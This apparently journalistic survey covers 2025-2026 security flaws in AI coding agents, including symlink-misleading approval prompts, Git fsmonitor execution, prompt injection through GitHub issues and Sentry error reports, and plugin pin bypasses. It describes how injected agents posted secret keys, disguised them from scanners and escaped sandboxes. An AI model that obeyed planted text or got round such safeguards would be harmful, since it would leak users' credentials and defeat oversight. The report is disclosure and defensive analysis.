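| Amazon | Not in the study | Amazon Q: released a fix on 27 May 2026 (CVE-2026-12958) |
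| Augment | Not in the study | Acknowledged the report; no fix by 8 July 2026 |
| Cognition | Not in the study | Windsurf: acknowledged the report; no fix by 8 July 2026 |

TrustFall has no column because only Anthropic's answer is on record. Adversa AI tested the other three products after Anthropic declined the report. It chose not to disclose the behaviour separately for each product because it regarded it as a shared convention rather than a bug in any one of them.

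Google's two responses look inconsistent. It told Adversa AI that a user who clones a malicious project and approves a command is attacking themselves, yet it fixed Antigravity's handling of links in the same month. One difference is that SymJack used a shell command the user had approved, while Wiz's attack went through the editor's own permission prompt. In both cases, though, the user approved a misleading description. Cursor was more consistent, since it acknowledged that SymJack was another way to exploit a flaw it already knew about. However, Wiz tested Cursor's view of proposed edits, so the fix in 3.0 alone does not show that shell copies in Cursor CLI are safe.

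### When Claude Code began to show where links lead

Published accounts date Claude Code's warning about links to February, May or July 2026. Wiz sent Anthropic its report on 14 February, and Anthropic closed it the next day. On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that, as a result of an internal review, the warning had been in the prompt for its file-editing tools since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February. Adversa AI saw prompts change between versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129, and claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.129* dates the later version to 6 May. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* places the warning around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

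Some of this conflict comes from treating two kinds of write as one. Anthropic's February date concerns the agent's own editing tools, while SymJack used the shell. Anthropic could have added a warning for the editing tools in February and one for shell writes in May. ITPro's date may come from Wiz's statement that versions from 2.1.173 warn users, but the warning could have appeared in an earlier version.

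Wiz's evidence is harder to reconcile with the claim that the warning arrived on 5 February. Wiz lists 2.1.42, which Anthropic released on 13 February, as the affected version, and its screenshots show a prompt without a warning. Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.32 do not list a warning about links, though they may be incomplete. The notes for 2.1.49, released on 19 February, list a relevant change that made prompts from path-safety checks show the reason for the restriction "instead of a bare prompt with no context".

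Judging from the release notes, 2.1.32 most likely added a check that detected such links and made Claude Code ask for approval, but the prompt often didn't show users why it had appeared until 2.1.49. Anthropic would then be right about when the check was added, and Wiz would be right about what users saw. Alternatively, the February warning may have covered only some targets, which would match what Adversa AI found in May.

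In Adversa AI's tests of version 2.1.129, a link to the user's machine-wide Claude Code settings produced a clear warning with the real path. A link to the project's MCP configuration produced a warning about a sensitive file, but it showed the link's path instead of the real one. When a link pointed to a login key outside the project, the only hint was in a secondary option that offered permanent access to the folder. Adversa AI summarised these results more favourably, writing that the new version simply shows the real destination.

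Claude Code's handling of links has therefore improved in stages. Two earlier flaws had let a link bypass a rule that forbade access to a file. Anthropic fixed the first in version 1.0.120 (Miggo, *CVE-2025-59829*) and the second in version 2.1.7 (Vulners, *CVE-2026-25724*). From June 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* (2026), Claude Code also asked before writing to files that run when a terminal opens, one of the targets Wiz had used. On 9 November Anthropic extended its path checks to copy and move commands that the agent calls by their full path on disk. Until then, those checks had depended on how the agent wrote the command.

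A prompt can also record an approval the user didn't intend. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) describes a bug in which a keystroke meant to close the prompt's comment box approved the edit and allowed further edits for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed it in August.

### Who is responsible for a misinformed yes

Anthropic told both companies that the user has already made the decision. The user confirms that they trust the folder when the session starts, and in the link attacks they also approve the particular action. OpenAI's bug-report program made a similar argument about SymJack, calling the attack theoretical and saying that the user approves the copy. Google called it a self-attack by a single user.

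There is a good case for this position. A developer who trusts a project will usually build it or run its tests, and the project's author can already use either step to run code on the machine. No vendor can make a hostile project safe to work in. Teams also have legitimate reasons to share server settings through a repository. Each extra prompt makes people more likely to click without reading, and developers are used to trusting a whole folder in VS Code.

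Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary at the trust prompt, but objects that users do not know what they are agreeing to. It argues that a reasonable person takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code in it, not giving permission to start programs that can read everything else on the machine. Wiz makes the same point about approving single actions, arguing that a user cannot make a meaningful decision about a file the prompt does not name. Wiz says it has no definitive answer to how far a tool should protect users from a deceptive project.

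The vendors' argument is stronger for TrustFall than for the link attacks. Claude Code's trust prompt left out something important, but a cautious user could have found it in the project's settings. In SymJack and in GhostApproval's misleading prompts, even someone who reads the question carefully will be wrong about which file will change. The harness can correct this more easily than the user, because a program can find a link's target instantly. GhostApproval changes files outside the folder, so trust in the folder does not obviously extend to them.

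Manual mode's prompt before a write outside the project is useful only if the harness can tell which writes are outside. In Accept Edits mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically approves edits and simple file commands inside the project and asks about those outside. If the path check reads only a symbolic link's name and not its target, the user may see no prompt. Anthropic fixed one such case in the release that followed 2.1.68, which came out on 4 March 2026.

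Consent is also a poor defence when an agent acts without it. Windsurf and Amazon Q wrote to the disk before the user could refuse, and Augment never asked for consent. In a build pipeline, only the person who set it up could have consented, perhaps months before the hostile pull request arrived.

Vendors also disagree about what a project should be allowed to do once the user trusts it. The same Amazon bulletin covers CVE-2026-12957, a flaw that let a malicious project run commands and steal cloud keys after the user had trusted the workspace, according to The Hacker News. Amazon treated this as a vulnerability, whereas Anthropic had called roughly the same behaviour intended in the case of TrustFall. Anthropic later improved its prompts, but that is weaker evidence against its position, because a company can make a prompt clearer without accepting that the old one was a security flaw.

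Part of the disagreement is about Anthropic's rules for bug reports, which exclude links and renamed commands that people use to get round permission prompts. Adversa AI reads that exclusion as covering a developer's own shortcuts, not links that an attacker has planted, but concedes that the text supports either reading. Neither Adversa AI nor Wiz measured how developers unaware of the attack would respond to the prompts, so their studies can't show how many people a clearer question would have protected.

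The classification matters to organisations with many agents because their security teams often rely on CVE notices to decide which machines need an urgent update. Those teams would have received notices for Cursor 3.0 and for Amazon's fix. Adversa AI and Wiz list no CVEs for the changes to Claude Code's prompts, so teams could have left older versions running without knowing that the prompts could name the wrong file.

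## IDEsaster and GitSpawn: flaws inherited from editors and Git

Many coding agents run inside a code editor, and nearly all call Git, the program that records a project's history. Editors and Git have long had features that fetch data from the internet or start other programs. Their designers assumed that a person would configure these features and decide when to use them. But an agent can change the settings itself, and it calls Git automatically, often in a folder the user has just opened.

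IDEsaster and GitSpawn are both laboratory demonstrations. IDEsaster, which the security researcher Ari Marzouk published in December 2025, relies on agents changing files that the editor acts on. GitSpawn, which the company Manifold Security published in September 2026, relies on automatic calls to Git.

### When the editor acts on an agent's edit

The name IDEsaster comes from IDE, short for integrated development environment, a code editor with tools for running and checking programs. An attack begins with prompt injection in something the agent reads. The misled model then does something the agent is allowed to do, such as editing a project file. An ordinary feature of the editor responds to the edited file and causes the harm.

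One such feature checks structured data files against a schema, a description of the format the file should follow. A file can give a web address for its schema, which the editor then fetches. If a misled model writes in an address on the attacker's server and includes a secret in it, the editor sends the secret there when it requests the schema. A check on the agent's own network requests doesn't block this, because the agent only edited a file.

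Other editor features start programs, and the editor's settings can specify which program to use for a job such as checking code for errors. If the agent treats the settings file like any other project file, a misled model can edit the file to make the editor start a program the attacker chose. In both examples, the agent's permission check covered the edit but not what the editor would do with it.

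Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities over six months, and 24 of them received CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said that several attack chains worked against every AI editor he tested. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, which interviewed him, traces the flaws to the base editor layer that these products share. The total therefore probably counts some chains once for each product. It also doesn't measure how often a model would follow the planted text.

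Microsoft left the VS Code feature unchanged but made Copilot ask the user before writing to sensitive configuration files, including the editor's settings. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by the security researcher ahacker1, then described a way to bypass this check that an automated tool from the company Hacktron had found. One of Copilot's editing tools could rename a file as part of an edit. The check covered only the file's original path, so an edit that appeared harmless could overwrite a protected file outside the project. SymJack and GhostApproval exploited a similar mistake, in which the agent asked about one path and wrote to another.

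### A program that starts during a status check

Git can be slow in a large project because it has to check every file for changes. Since 2018, a setting called core.fsmonitor has let developers name a helper program that tells Git which files may have changed. Git runs this helper during many routine operations, including a status check. Git reads the setting from the repository's configuration, so whoever wrote that configuration chooses the program Git runs.

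Coding agents run status checks in the background to find out which branch they are on and which files have changed. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found that seven command-line agents did this without first neutralising the repository's configuration: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Grok Build, Hermes Agent, the open-source agent goose and Alibaba's Qwen Code. He reported eight flaws, two of them in Claude Code.

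Approval prompts and sandboxes did not stop the helper because they apply to actions the model requests, and the agent's own code had started Git. The trust prompt could have stopped it, but in Claude Code and Hermes Agent the helper started before the user accepted that prompt. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the helper started before the user had logged in to Qwen Code and at the first keystroke in Grok Build. In goose, it started only after the user ran the review command, but before goose contacted its model.

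*Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, by Yaniv Nizry, describes how the code-analysis company Sonar had earlier found this flaw in Claude Code. From version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, Claude Code no longer ran the status check before the user answered the trust prompt. But version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the answer, and Nizry found a combination of settings that made one of them start a program. Anthropic fixed this by version 2.0.71 in December. Manifold found the original behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, and Anthropic fixed it by 2.1.196.

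The second flaw Rosales found in Claude Code was in a command that sends code to the cloud for review, and it involved a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, notes that Anthropic added this command after Sonar's fix and that the new code did not remove the dangerous setting.

### Which agents have fixes

Four of the eight flaws were still open when Manifold retested them on 1 September 2026, the day it published.

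| Agent | Vendor's response | State on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, start-up check | Closed as a duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | Published three CVEs | Fixed in command-line version 0.131.0 and in the desktop apps |
| Cursor | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed, with no advisory found |
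| goose | Acknowledged the report | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code | Accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Closed as a duplicate | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No assessment after six contacts | Open in 0.21.0 |

By paddo's count, vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates, which suggests that the flaw was not hard to find. OpenAI's three CVEs credit three unrelated research groups. When xAI closed Manifold's report, it cited an earlier one that had been closed as "informative", a label for reports that a vendor doesn't consider a security problem.

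Later evidence mostly concerns Claude Code. paddo tested the start-up flaw on version 2.1.259 in non-interactive mode, and the planted program did not run. On 9 September the security company grith examined three versions from 2.1.263 to 2.1.266. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reports that all three contained code to blank the file-monitor setting when calling Git. grith infers that Anthropic dealt with the cloud-review flaw between 2.1.252 and 2.1.263. The inference is weak because that flaw uses a different setting, and grith does not know which one.

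Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026), dated 28 September, still lists the cloud-review flaw as unresolved, but it describes the situation "nine days on", which suggests its information dates from about 10 September. For Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes Agent, the latest public test appears to be Manifold's, so it is unclear whether their current versions are safe.

### Cloned repositories and copied folders

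Every Git project on a developer's machine has a hidden folder called .git, which holds its history and local configuration. When a developer clones a repository, Git creates a new .git folder and downloads the project's files and history, but not its local configuration. Fetching and pulling don't transfer the configuration either, so an ordinary clone cannot deliver GitSpawn.

Copying a project folder can carry over its .git folder and the settings inside. An archive of a whole project normally includes both, and all of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip file. Shared drives, synchronised folders and USB sticks also preserve them. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026), which describes a related flaw, lists two more routes: caches that build pipelines reuse and ready-made development environments.

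An archive from a client can therefore be riskier than a stranger's public repository, even though a developer may be wary of the repository and open the archive without thinking. Digital Matters notes that web agencies often receive an existing site as a folder because the client never had a repository to share. The client need not be malicious, since an earlier contractor could have added the setting.

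A cloned project can sometimes carry the attack too. Steven's March 2022 advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, describes a project with a second repository in one of its subfolders. Git delivers the inner repository's configuration as ordinary project files. A status check at the top of the project is safe, but one inside the subfolder starts the attacker's program. In October 2022 Git added an optional setting to refuse such inner repositories. Some commentary on GitSpawn recommends that setting, but when grith tested it against a copied folder, the planted program still ran. Blanking the file-monitor setting for that one call to Git did stop it.

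GitLab warns that a misled agent already working on the machine could also write the dangerous configuration into a repository that the developer had cloned normally.

A clone can still carry other attacks. Sonar found a separate flaw in Claude Code's project settings, which are copied with the project's files, so Nizry's warning about cloning applies to that flaw, not the Git one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Manifold also found that a cloned repository could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the user saw a trust prompt. Cursor fixed that flaw in three days. Rapid7 lists a flaw in Claude Code, fixed in version 2.1.163, that involved the same file-monitor feature but depended on a cloned repository containing prompt injection. Digital Matters warns against confusing it with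 GitSpawn.

Cursor on Windows had a simpler problem. When it opened a project, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project itself, and would run a file there that had the right name. The security firm Mindgard reported this in December 2025. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) found no patch in mid-July, though Mindgard's last test was on a version from April. Mindgard's founder said that Cursor introduced the problem after copying VS Code's code to build its own editor, rather than inheriting it from VS Code, which does not behave this way.

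### Two attacks with different limits

Like any other attack that relies on planted text, IDEsaster is not certain to work. GitSpawn does not involve the model, so on a vulnerable version the program starts whenever the agent makes the relevant call to Git.

IDEsaster is easier to deliver, however, because its planted text can arrive in an ordinary clone, a web page or anything else the agent reads. GitSpawn needs a folder with its configuration intact, which makes it harder to use in a mass attack on strangers. But if a company keeps projects on a synchronised drive, one altered configuration could reach everyone who opens the folder with a vulnerable agent.

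Attackers can also combine the two methods. *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server Enable File Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Cyata showed this with Anthropic's official MCP server for Git. The server let an agent create a repository in any folder and failed to enforce a limit on which repositories it could use. It also passed some arguments to Git unchecked. In Cyata's scenario, planted text led the model to create a repository and write a dangerous setting into it through a second MCP server. A routine Git operation then ran the attacker's program without checking whether it was safe.

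### Who should fix a shared component

When Steven reported the file-monitor problem to software vendors in 2021, some replied that Git should fix it, arguing that checking the status of an untrusted repository should be safe. Fixing it in Git has a practical advantage, since one change could protect every agent, including those whose makers don't answer security reports. Similarly, in Cyata's case, Anthropic maintained the shared MCP server, so it could remove the repository-creation tool for everyone who updated.

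Steven disagreed with those vendors and got the strong sense that Git's security team did too. They regarded a repository's ability to name helper programs as a feature that developers rely on. Steven quotes a 2017 warning on Git's mailing list that a great many options can run commands. Git's maintainers would probably miss some if they marked the unsafe ones individually, and would disrupt many people's work if they disabled such options by default.

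Under that view, any program that calls Git without being asked is responsible. VS Code's developers accepted that responsibility in December 2021 and stopped the editor from running Git until the user trusted the project. JetBrains made a similar change to its editors. Fish, a command-line program that displays a project's status, kept running Git but overrode the dangerous setting. The makers of coding agents therefore had two published solutions before most of their products existed.

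Both solutions have weaknesses. Waiting for trust covers every Git setting, but only if every early call waits. Sonar found five that did not, and a later version of Claude Code brought back the original one. Waiting also stops protecting users once they accept the trust prompt, which they may well do for a colleague's archive. Overriding individual settings still protects them after that, but paddo objects that each new feature that calls Git must repeat the overrides.

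DeepSeek-Reasonix, a desktop program for developers working with AI assistants, already blocked several dangerous Git features, including the file monitor. But GitLab reported that it did not block filters, even though a comment in its own code named them. A project can define a filter to process files before Git compares them, so viewing a file's changes could start an attacker's program. The project's author can give the filter any name, so a fixed list of forbidden settings cannot cover it. GitLab advises tool makers to override every relevant setting, including each filter the project defines, or to avoid the parts of Git that run them. The maintainers released a fix on 30 September 2026.

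Agent makers have the stronger duty for now, because only they can tell when their software is calling Git automatically in a folder that may be unchecked. Similarly, an editor can't easily tell whether a person or a misled model changed its settings, but the agent can detect when it is making the change. Git's maintainers could make the work much easier by adding an optional mode that ignores every program named in a repository's own configuration. Agents could use it for background checks without affecting developers who rely on those features. Without something like it, each agent maker has to maintain its own defences. GitLab says it has found the same class of flaw in several other widely used coding agents, whose names it is withholding until fixes are available.

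## Attacks through public issues and error reports

Most of the attacks described so far begin when a developer opens a malicious folder. An attacker can skip that step if a coding agent already reads text from strangers. Almost anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub project, and some projects run an agent in a build pipeline to sort each new issue or review each pull request, so the agent starts automatically when an attacker submits one. Text from strangers can also reach a developer's laptop, for example when an MCP server fetches error reports from a monitoring service.

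### How an issue reaches the agent

A GitHub pipeline follows a workflow, a file in the project that lists the events that start a job and the steps to run. A workflow that responds to new issues puts each issue's title and text into the agent's conversation, alongside the maintainers' instructions. The job runs on a temporary machine that often holds a token for the repository and a key for the model service. Nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so the workflow and the agent's default settings determine in advance which tools the agent may use.

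*PromptPwnd*, written by Daelman for the company Aikido Security, describes this weakness in pipelines that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's AI Inference service. Aikido found it in at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's Gemini CLI repository, which Google then patched.

In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a set of attacks called Comment and Control. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that the attacker needs no server, because both the planted text and the stolen keys pass through GitHub. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put the title of a pull request into the model's standing instructions. When Guan wrote a malicious title, the agent posted its own keys in a public comment as if they were review findings. Google's agent also posted its key in a comment.

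GitHub's Copilot agent had stronger defenses. GitHub removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, scanned output for secrets and restricted network access. But the parent process that had started it still held the secrets, and the agent could read them there. The agent then disguised them from the scanner and sent them out in an ordinary Git push. This attack required a person to assign the issue to Copilot, though the planted text was invisible on the page. GitHub at first called the problem a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500.

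In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a similar leak in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, a component that workflows can call to run Claude Code. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the sandbox covered the agent's shell commands but not its file-reading tool, which could still reach the secrets. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128.

### Novee's attacks on three vendors

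Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, disclosed attacks on the pipelines of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in July 2026 and presented them in full at the Black Hat conference in August. He tested each company's agent on the company's own repository with its default configuration. Witts points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (2026) that the vendors therefore could not blame users for misconfiguring the agents. The attacks were research demonstrations, and Anthropic paid a bounty for each round of findings.

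The attacks used prompt injection only to deliver the request, and Meged found the same underlying fault in all three products. One component marked something as safe, and a later component gave it more authority than the first had allowed for. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he gives the example of a harness that approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the command's output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he said, but together they can give a secret to anyone who reads the page.

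**Claude Code.** Meged broke Anthropic's defences three times, each time after the company had patched his previous attack. Claude Code Action pre-approved certain Git commands because the agent needed them to save its work. It had 23 checks for other commands hidden in them, but one Git option takes the name of a program to run. The checks treated that name as harmless text, and Git ran the program.

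Anthropic then removed the agent's general access to the shell. Claude Code still automatically approved certain read-only commands, some of which could read files outside the project. The pipeline published the results, including secrets. In his Black Hat talk, Meged said that Anthropic had at first considered the file reading outside its threat model but told him it would be interested in a way to get data out. After he found one, Anthropic closed that channel.

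In the third attack, Meged used Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool normally asks for permission, but Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish files. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of the flaw (CVE-2026-54316), explains that a workflow's own limits on tools also did not apply to these sites. Hugging Face shows download counts publicly, so a misled agent could encode a secret in them by choosing which of the attacker's files to fetch, without contacting a server the attacker controlled.

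**Gemini CLI.** Google used Gemini CLI to sort new issues in its own repository, in a mode that approved every tool call. The workflow listed the few commands the agent could run, but in that mode Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, an agent allowed to run one harmless command could therefore run any command. Google had also removed secrets from the agent's process but left them in the parent process, where the agent could read them. Guan had found the same mistake in Copilot.

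Gemini CLI had a second flaw, CVE-2026-12537. When the program ran without a person present, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded the environment variables stored there. A stranger could set those variables in a pull request and use them to run code on the pipeline's machine before the sandbox started, without involving the model.

**Codex.** OpenAI had a workflow that looked for duplicate issues by running Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read issue text written by a stranger and had little authority, while the second had more. Text planted in an issue could make the first run write an AGENTS.md file, which the second loaded as trusted instructions. Meged said in his talk that the workflow checked the first run's answer but not the files it left behind.

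OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and, by Meged's account, added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex's sandbox protects. When NVIDIA showed earlier that a malicious code library could plant an AGENTS.md, OpenAI replied that the file added little to the risk of the library itself. That argument would not have applied here, because the planted file gave the attacker authority that the first run lacked.

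The common fault fits the Codex attack best. Gemini CLI's ignored command list was closer to an ordinary bug, since the operator had set the right limit and the program failed to enforce it. Meged still makes a good case that patching one bypass at a time is not enough. He says that each of Anthropic's patches worked, but that he also learned from each one where to look next. He wants harnesses to check again when a component uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label.

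### Severity and fixes

| Flaw | Record | Severity, out of 10 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: site approved in advance | CVE-2026-54316 | 6.0 | Claude Code 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI: automatic folder trust | CVE-2026-12537 | 10.0 | Gemini CLI 0.39.1; Google's GitHub action 0.1.22 |
| Gemini CLI: command list ignored | Google's advisory, shared with the flaw above | 10.0 for the advisory as a whole | Gemini CLI 0.39.1 |
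| Codex: folder shared between two runs | No CVE | No published score | Separate jobs in OpenAI's workflow |

The scores use CVSS, the standard severity scale, and depend heavily on its version and on who applies it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the Claude Code flaw at 9.1 under the older version 3.1, while the official record lists it at 6.0 under version 4.0. The official score assumes that some conditions must already be in place and that a user plays a passive part. Those assumptions fit a developer working at a laptop, but in a pipeline that reads every new issue, a stranger can supply the planted text at any time, so 6.0 probably understates the danger there.

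Sources also differ on what the score of 10.0 for Gemini CLI covers. Witts attaches it to the secrets left in the parent process, but MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the malicious environment values. Mitchell (2026), in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat*, likewise links the score to an attack that runs before the model receives its first prompt. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, scores the same flaw 7.8 under version 3, while Google's advisory scores it 10.0 under version 3.1.

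The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged in both CVE records that attackers could automate the Gemini attack and gain total control, but that the Claude Code attack could not be automated and had only partial impact. In June 2026, CISA knew of no real attacks using either flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) still listed none for Gemini CLI on 15 November.

### Why copied workflows spread a weakness

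Few maintainers design an agent workflow from scratch. They can copy a vendor's example into their project and call the vendor's action from it, so a flaw in the example or the action gives thousands of projects the same weakness. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* makes this point about Novee's findings, because the vendors shipped defaults similar to those Meged had attacked.

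One mode of Claude Code Action checked that a request came from a person's account before starting the agent, but another mode did not. GMO Flatt Security found that an attacker could use this gap to start workflows with untrusted text, including the one that sorted issues in Anthropic's own repository. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 and says that an attacker could steal secrets from any repository running the vulnerable workflow and push malicious code to it.

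How easily a vendor can fix a flaw depends on where it is. If it is in the action or the agent, one release can protect every project that updates automatically. Google's action runs the newest Gemini CLI by default, and according to GitLab, Claude Code users with automatic updates already had the fix for CVE-2026-54316 when the advisory came out. Projects that pin a specific version have to update it themselves, though pinning is otherwise a sensible precaution because it stops a malicious release from being installed automatically.

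If the flaw is in the workflow file, the vendor can't fix the copies in other projects. OpenAI separated the two Codex runs in its own repository, but a project that had copied the old design would still run both in the same folder. Each maintainer has to notice the problem and change the file.

Google's fix arrived automatically but still required work from maintainers. Gemini CLI stopped trusting folders in pipelines, so workflows that relied on that trust no longer loaded their settings. Google told maintainers to review each workflow, harden any that handles material from strangers, and then declare the folder trusted. A maintainer could skip the hardening and just declare the folder trusted, which would bring back much of the old exposure.

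The number of affected projects is uncertain, and neither Google's advisory nor the CVE records include a count. Counting projects with similar configurations would not establish the number, because whether an attack works depends on the version, the secrets available and who can start the workflow.

### Agentjacking through error reports

In June 2026 the company Tenet Security described an attack, which it called agentjacking, that reaches agents on developers' machines. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. The code of a website that uses Sentry contains a credential for sending reports that any visitor can find. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, an attacker can use that credential to submit a false error report with any content.

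The attack takes effect only when a developer asks an agent to fix the project's unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, and the false error includes what looks like advice on how to solve the problem. Virtual Uncle's *A Fake Error Message Can Now Hijack Your AI Coding Agent* explains that the agent trusts this advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges.

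Sentry's check did not protect the agent because the credential identifies the website's project, not the person sending the report. This does little harm when a human reads the errors, since a developer would probably suspect a strange repair instruction. But the MCP server passes the report to the agent as trusted tool output, even though a stranger wrote part of it. The fault is similar to the one Meged found, but here the components belong to different companies.

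Tenet Security tested the attack on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and reported that it succeeded 85 per cent of the time. According to Hyrax (2026), the rate held across all three products and the testing covered more than 100 real organisations. Tenet's own summary, which is the safer guide, gives the figure as more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors, at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet describes the tests as controlled, and they were not a criminal campaign, but they went further than a laboratory demonstration because the agents belonged to real organisations.

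Tenet also found 2,388 exposed organisations using Sentry's public interfaces. According to Hyrax, 71 of them (about 3 per cent) have websites among the million most popular, so most of the others are probably small. The 85 per cent figure does not apply to all 2,388, because an organisation can accept false error reports without having a developer who connects an agent to Sentry, and a developer who has connected one may never ask it to read the false error.

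Malicious reports are hard to block on arrival. Visitors' browsers need the credential to report genuine errors, so Sentry can't simply make it secret. Sentry's MCP server could label the parts of a report that come from outside, but the model might still follow instructions in them. An agent could require approval for any command it proposes after reading an error report, but developers would then have to judge commands they had asked the agent to work out for them, many of which would be legitimate.

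### Pipelines and laptops compared

An attacker can choose when to attack a pipeline, because posting an issue may be enough to start the agent. Nobody has to approve the agent's actions, and the attacker can try again with different wording. In agentjacking, the attacker has to wait for a developer to ask the agent about errors. The developer may notice something odd, but may also be running the agent in a mode with few approval prompts.

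An attacker can usually reach a wider range of secrets on a developer's laptop than in a pipeline, because the attacker's program runs with the developer's own access. A pipeline holds only the secrets its workflow receives, which may be little more than a repository token and a model key. In a statement that Mitchell quotes, Anthropic said its exposure could affect "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". Maintainers can expose fewer secrets by keeping them out of any job that reads text from strangers.

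Even a few permissions can affect many people if they include the right to change or publish software. Google's Gemini CLI repository has more than 100,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), and Help Net Security says that millions of people install the Claude Code package. A compromised laptop first harms one developer and their employer, and the harm reaches the public only if that developer can publish software.

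Real attackers have already targeted pipelines, including in the hackerbot-claw campaign. In February 2026 an attacker compromised a workflow that used Claude Code Action in Cline, an open-source coding agent. trackr.live, citing The Hacker News, reports that the attacker stole a token for publishing Cline on npm and released a version containing an unauthorised agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours, so compromising one issue-reading agent gave the attacker a route to the machines of everyone who installed Cline in that time.

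Each pipeline job runs on a temporary machine, so an attacker can't simply leave a program running there. But jobs may share a cache, a store of files that saves them from repeating work. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack on the workflow that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. Planted text misled the agent, which escaped its sandbox through a debugging channel on the same machine and read secrets from another program's memory. Worty and Madder then used the shared cache to work towards altering the Codex package on npm. They published this in November, three months after Meged's talk. By then, OpenAI had separated the jobs in its duplicate-issue workflow. Separating jobs offers limited protection if a job that publishes software still loads files that an issue-reading job could have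 changed.

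## Plugin4Shell and the shared plugin supply

Developers choose which plugins to install, but a plugin's owner can keep changing it afterwards, including any hooks or MCP servers it contains.

### What a pinned plugin promises

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces. *Plugin4Shell* (Digital Matters, 2026) explains that a marketplace is a catalogue whose entries give the location of each plugin, often a Git repository. The marketplace's operator controls the entry, but the plugin's owner controls the repository and could replace the code after the operator has reviewed it.

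Pinning is meant to prevent this. The operator adds a commit hash to the catalogue entry, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. A commit is a saved version of a project, and Git computes its 40-character hash from the commit's contents, so changing one letter in one file produces a different hash. There are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible hashes, so two versions will not share one by accident.

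When the operator accepts a newer version of a plugin, it changes the pin, and agents with automatic updates fetch that version in the background. Claude Code and Codex do this by default. For each update, the user relies on the operator to review the new version and on the agent to install the version that was reviewed.

Pinning a plugin is meant only to keep its code the same. It does not make the plugin safe, since a careless reviewer can pin malicious code. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool describes a pinned installation as unaffected by later changes in the repository's branches.

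### The comparison that four agents left out

On 17 September 2026, the company Air Security published a way to break that promise in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Its researchers, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, called the flaw Plugin4Shell. All four agents requested the pinned version from Git, but none checked that they had received it.

The check was necessary because Git also lets a repository's owner name versions. Git could sometimes treat the hash as one of these names and supply the version the owner had given that name. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot had this problem. Gemini CLI fetched plugins differently, but a related ambiguity had the same result. In every case, the agent reported that it had successfully installed the plugin at the pinned commit.

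The weakness was in how the agents looked up the hash, so the attacker did not have to forge one. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that identifies the version now in the folder and stops if that version does not match the pin. Elad Meged had recommended the same kind of second check after his attacks on build pipelines.

A marketplace cannot make this comparison for the user. The pinned commit its reviewers examine is harmless, and the substitution happens later, when the agent fetches the plugin.

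### Reaching people who already have the plugin

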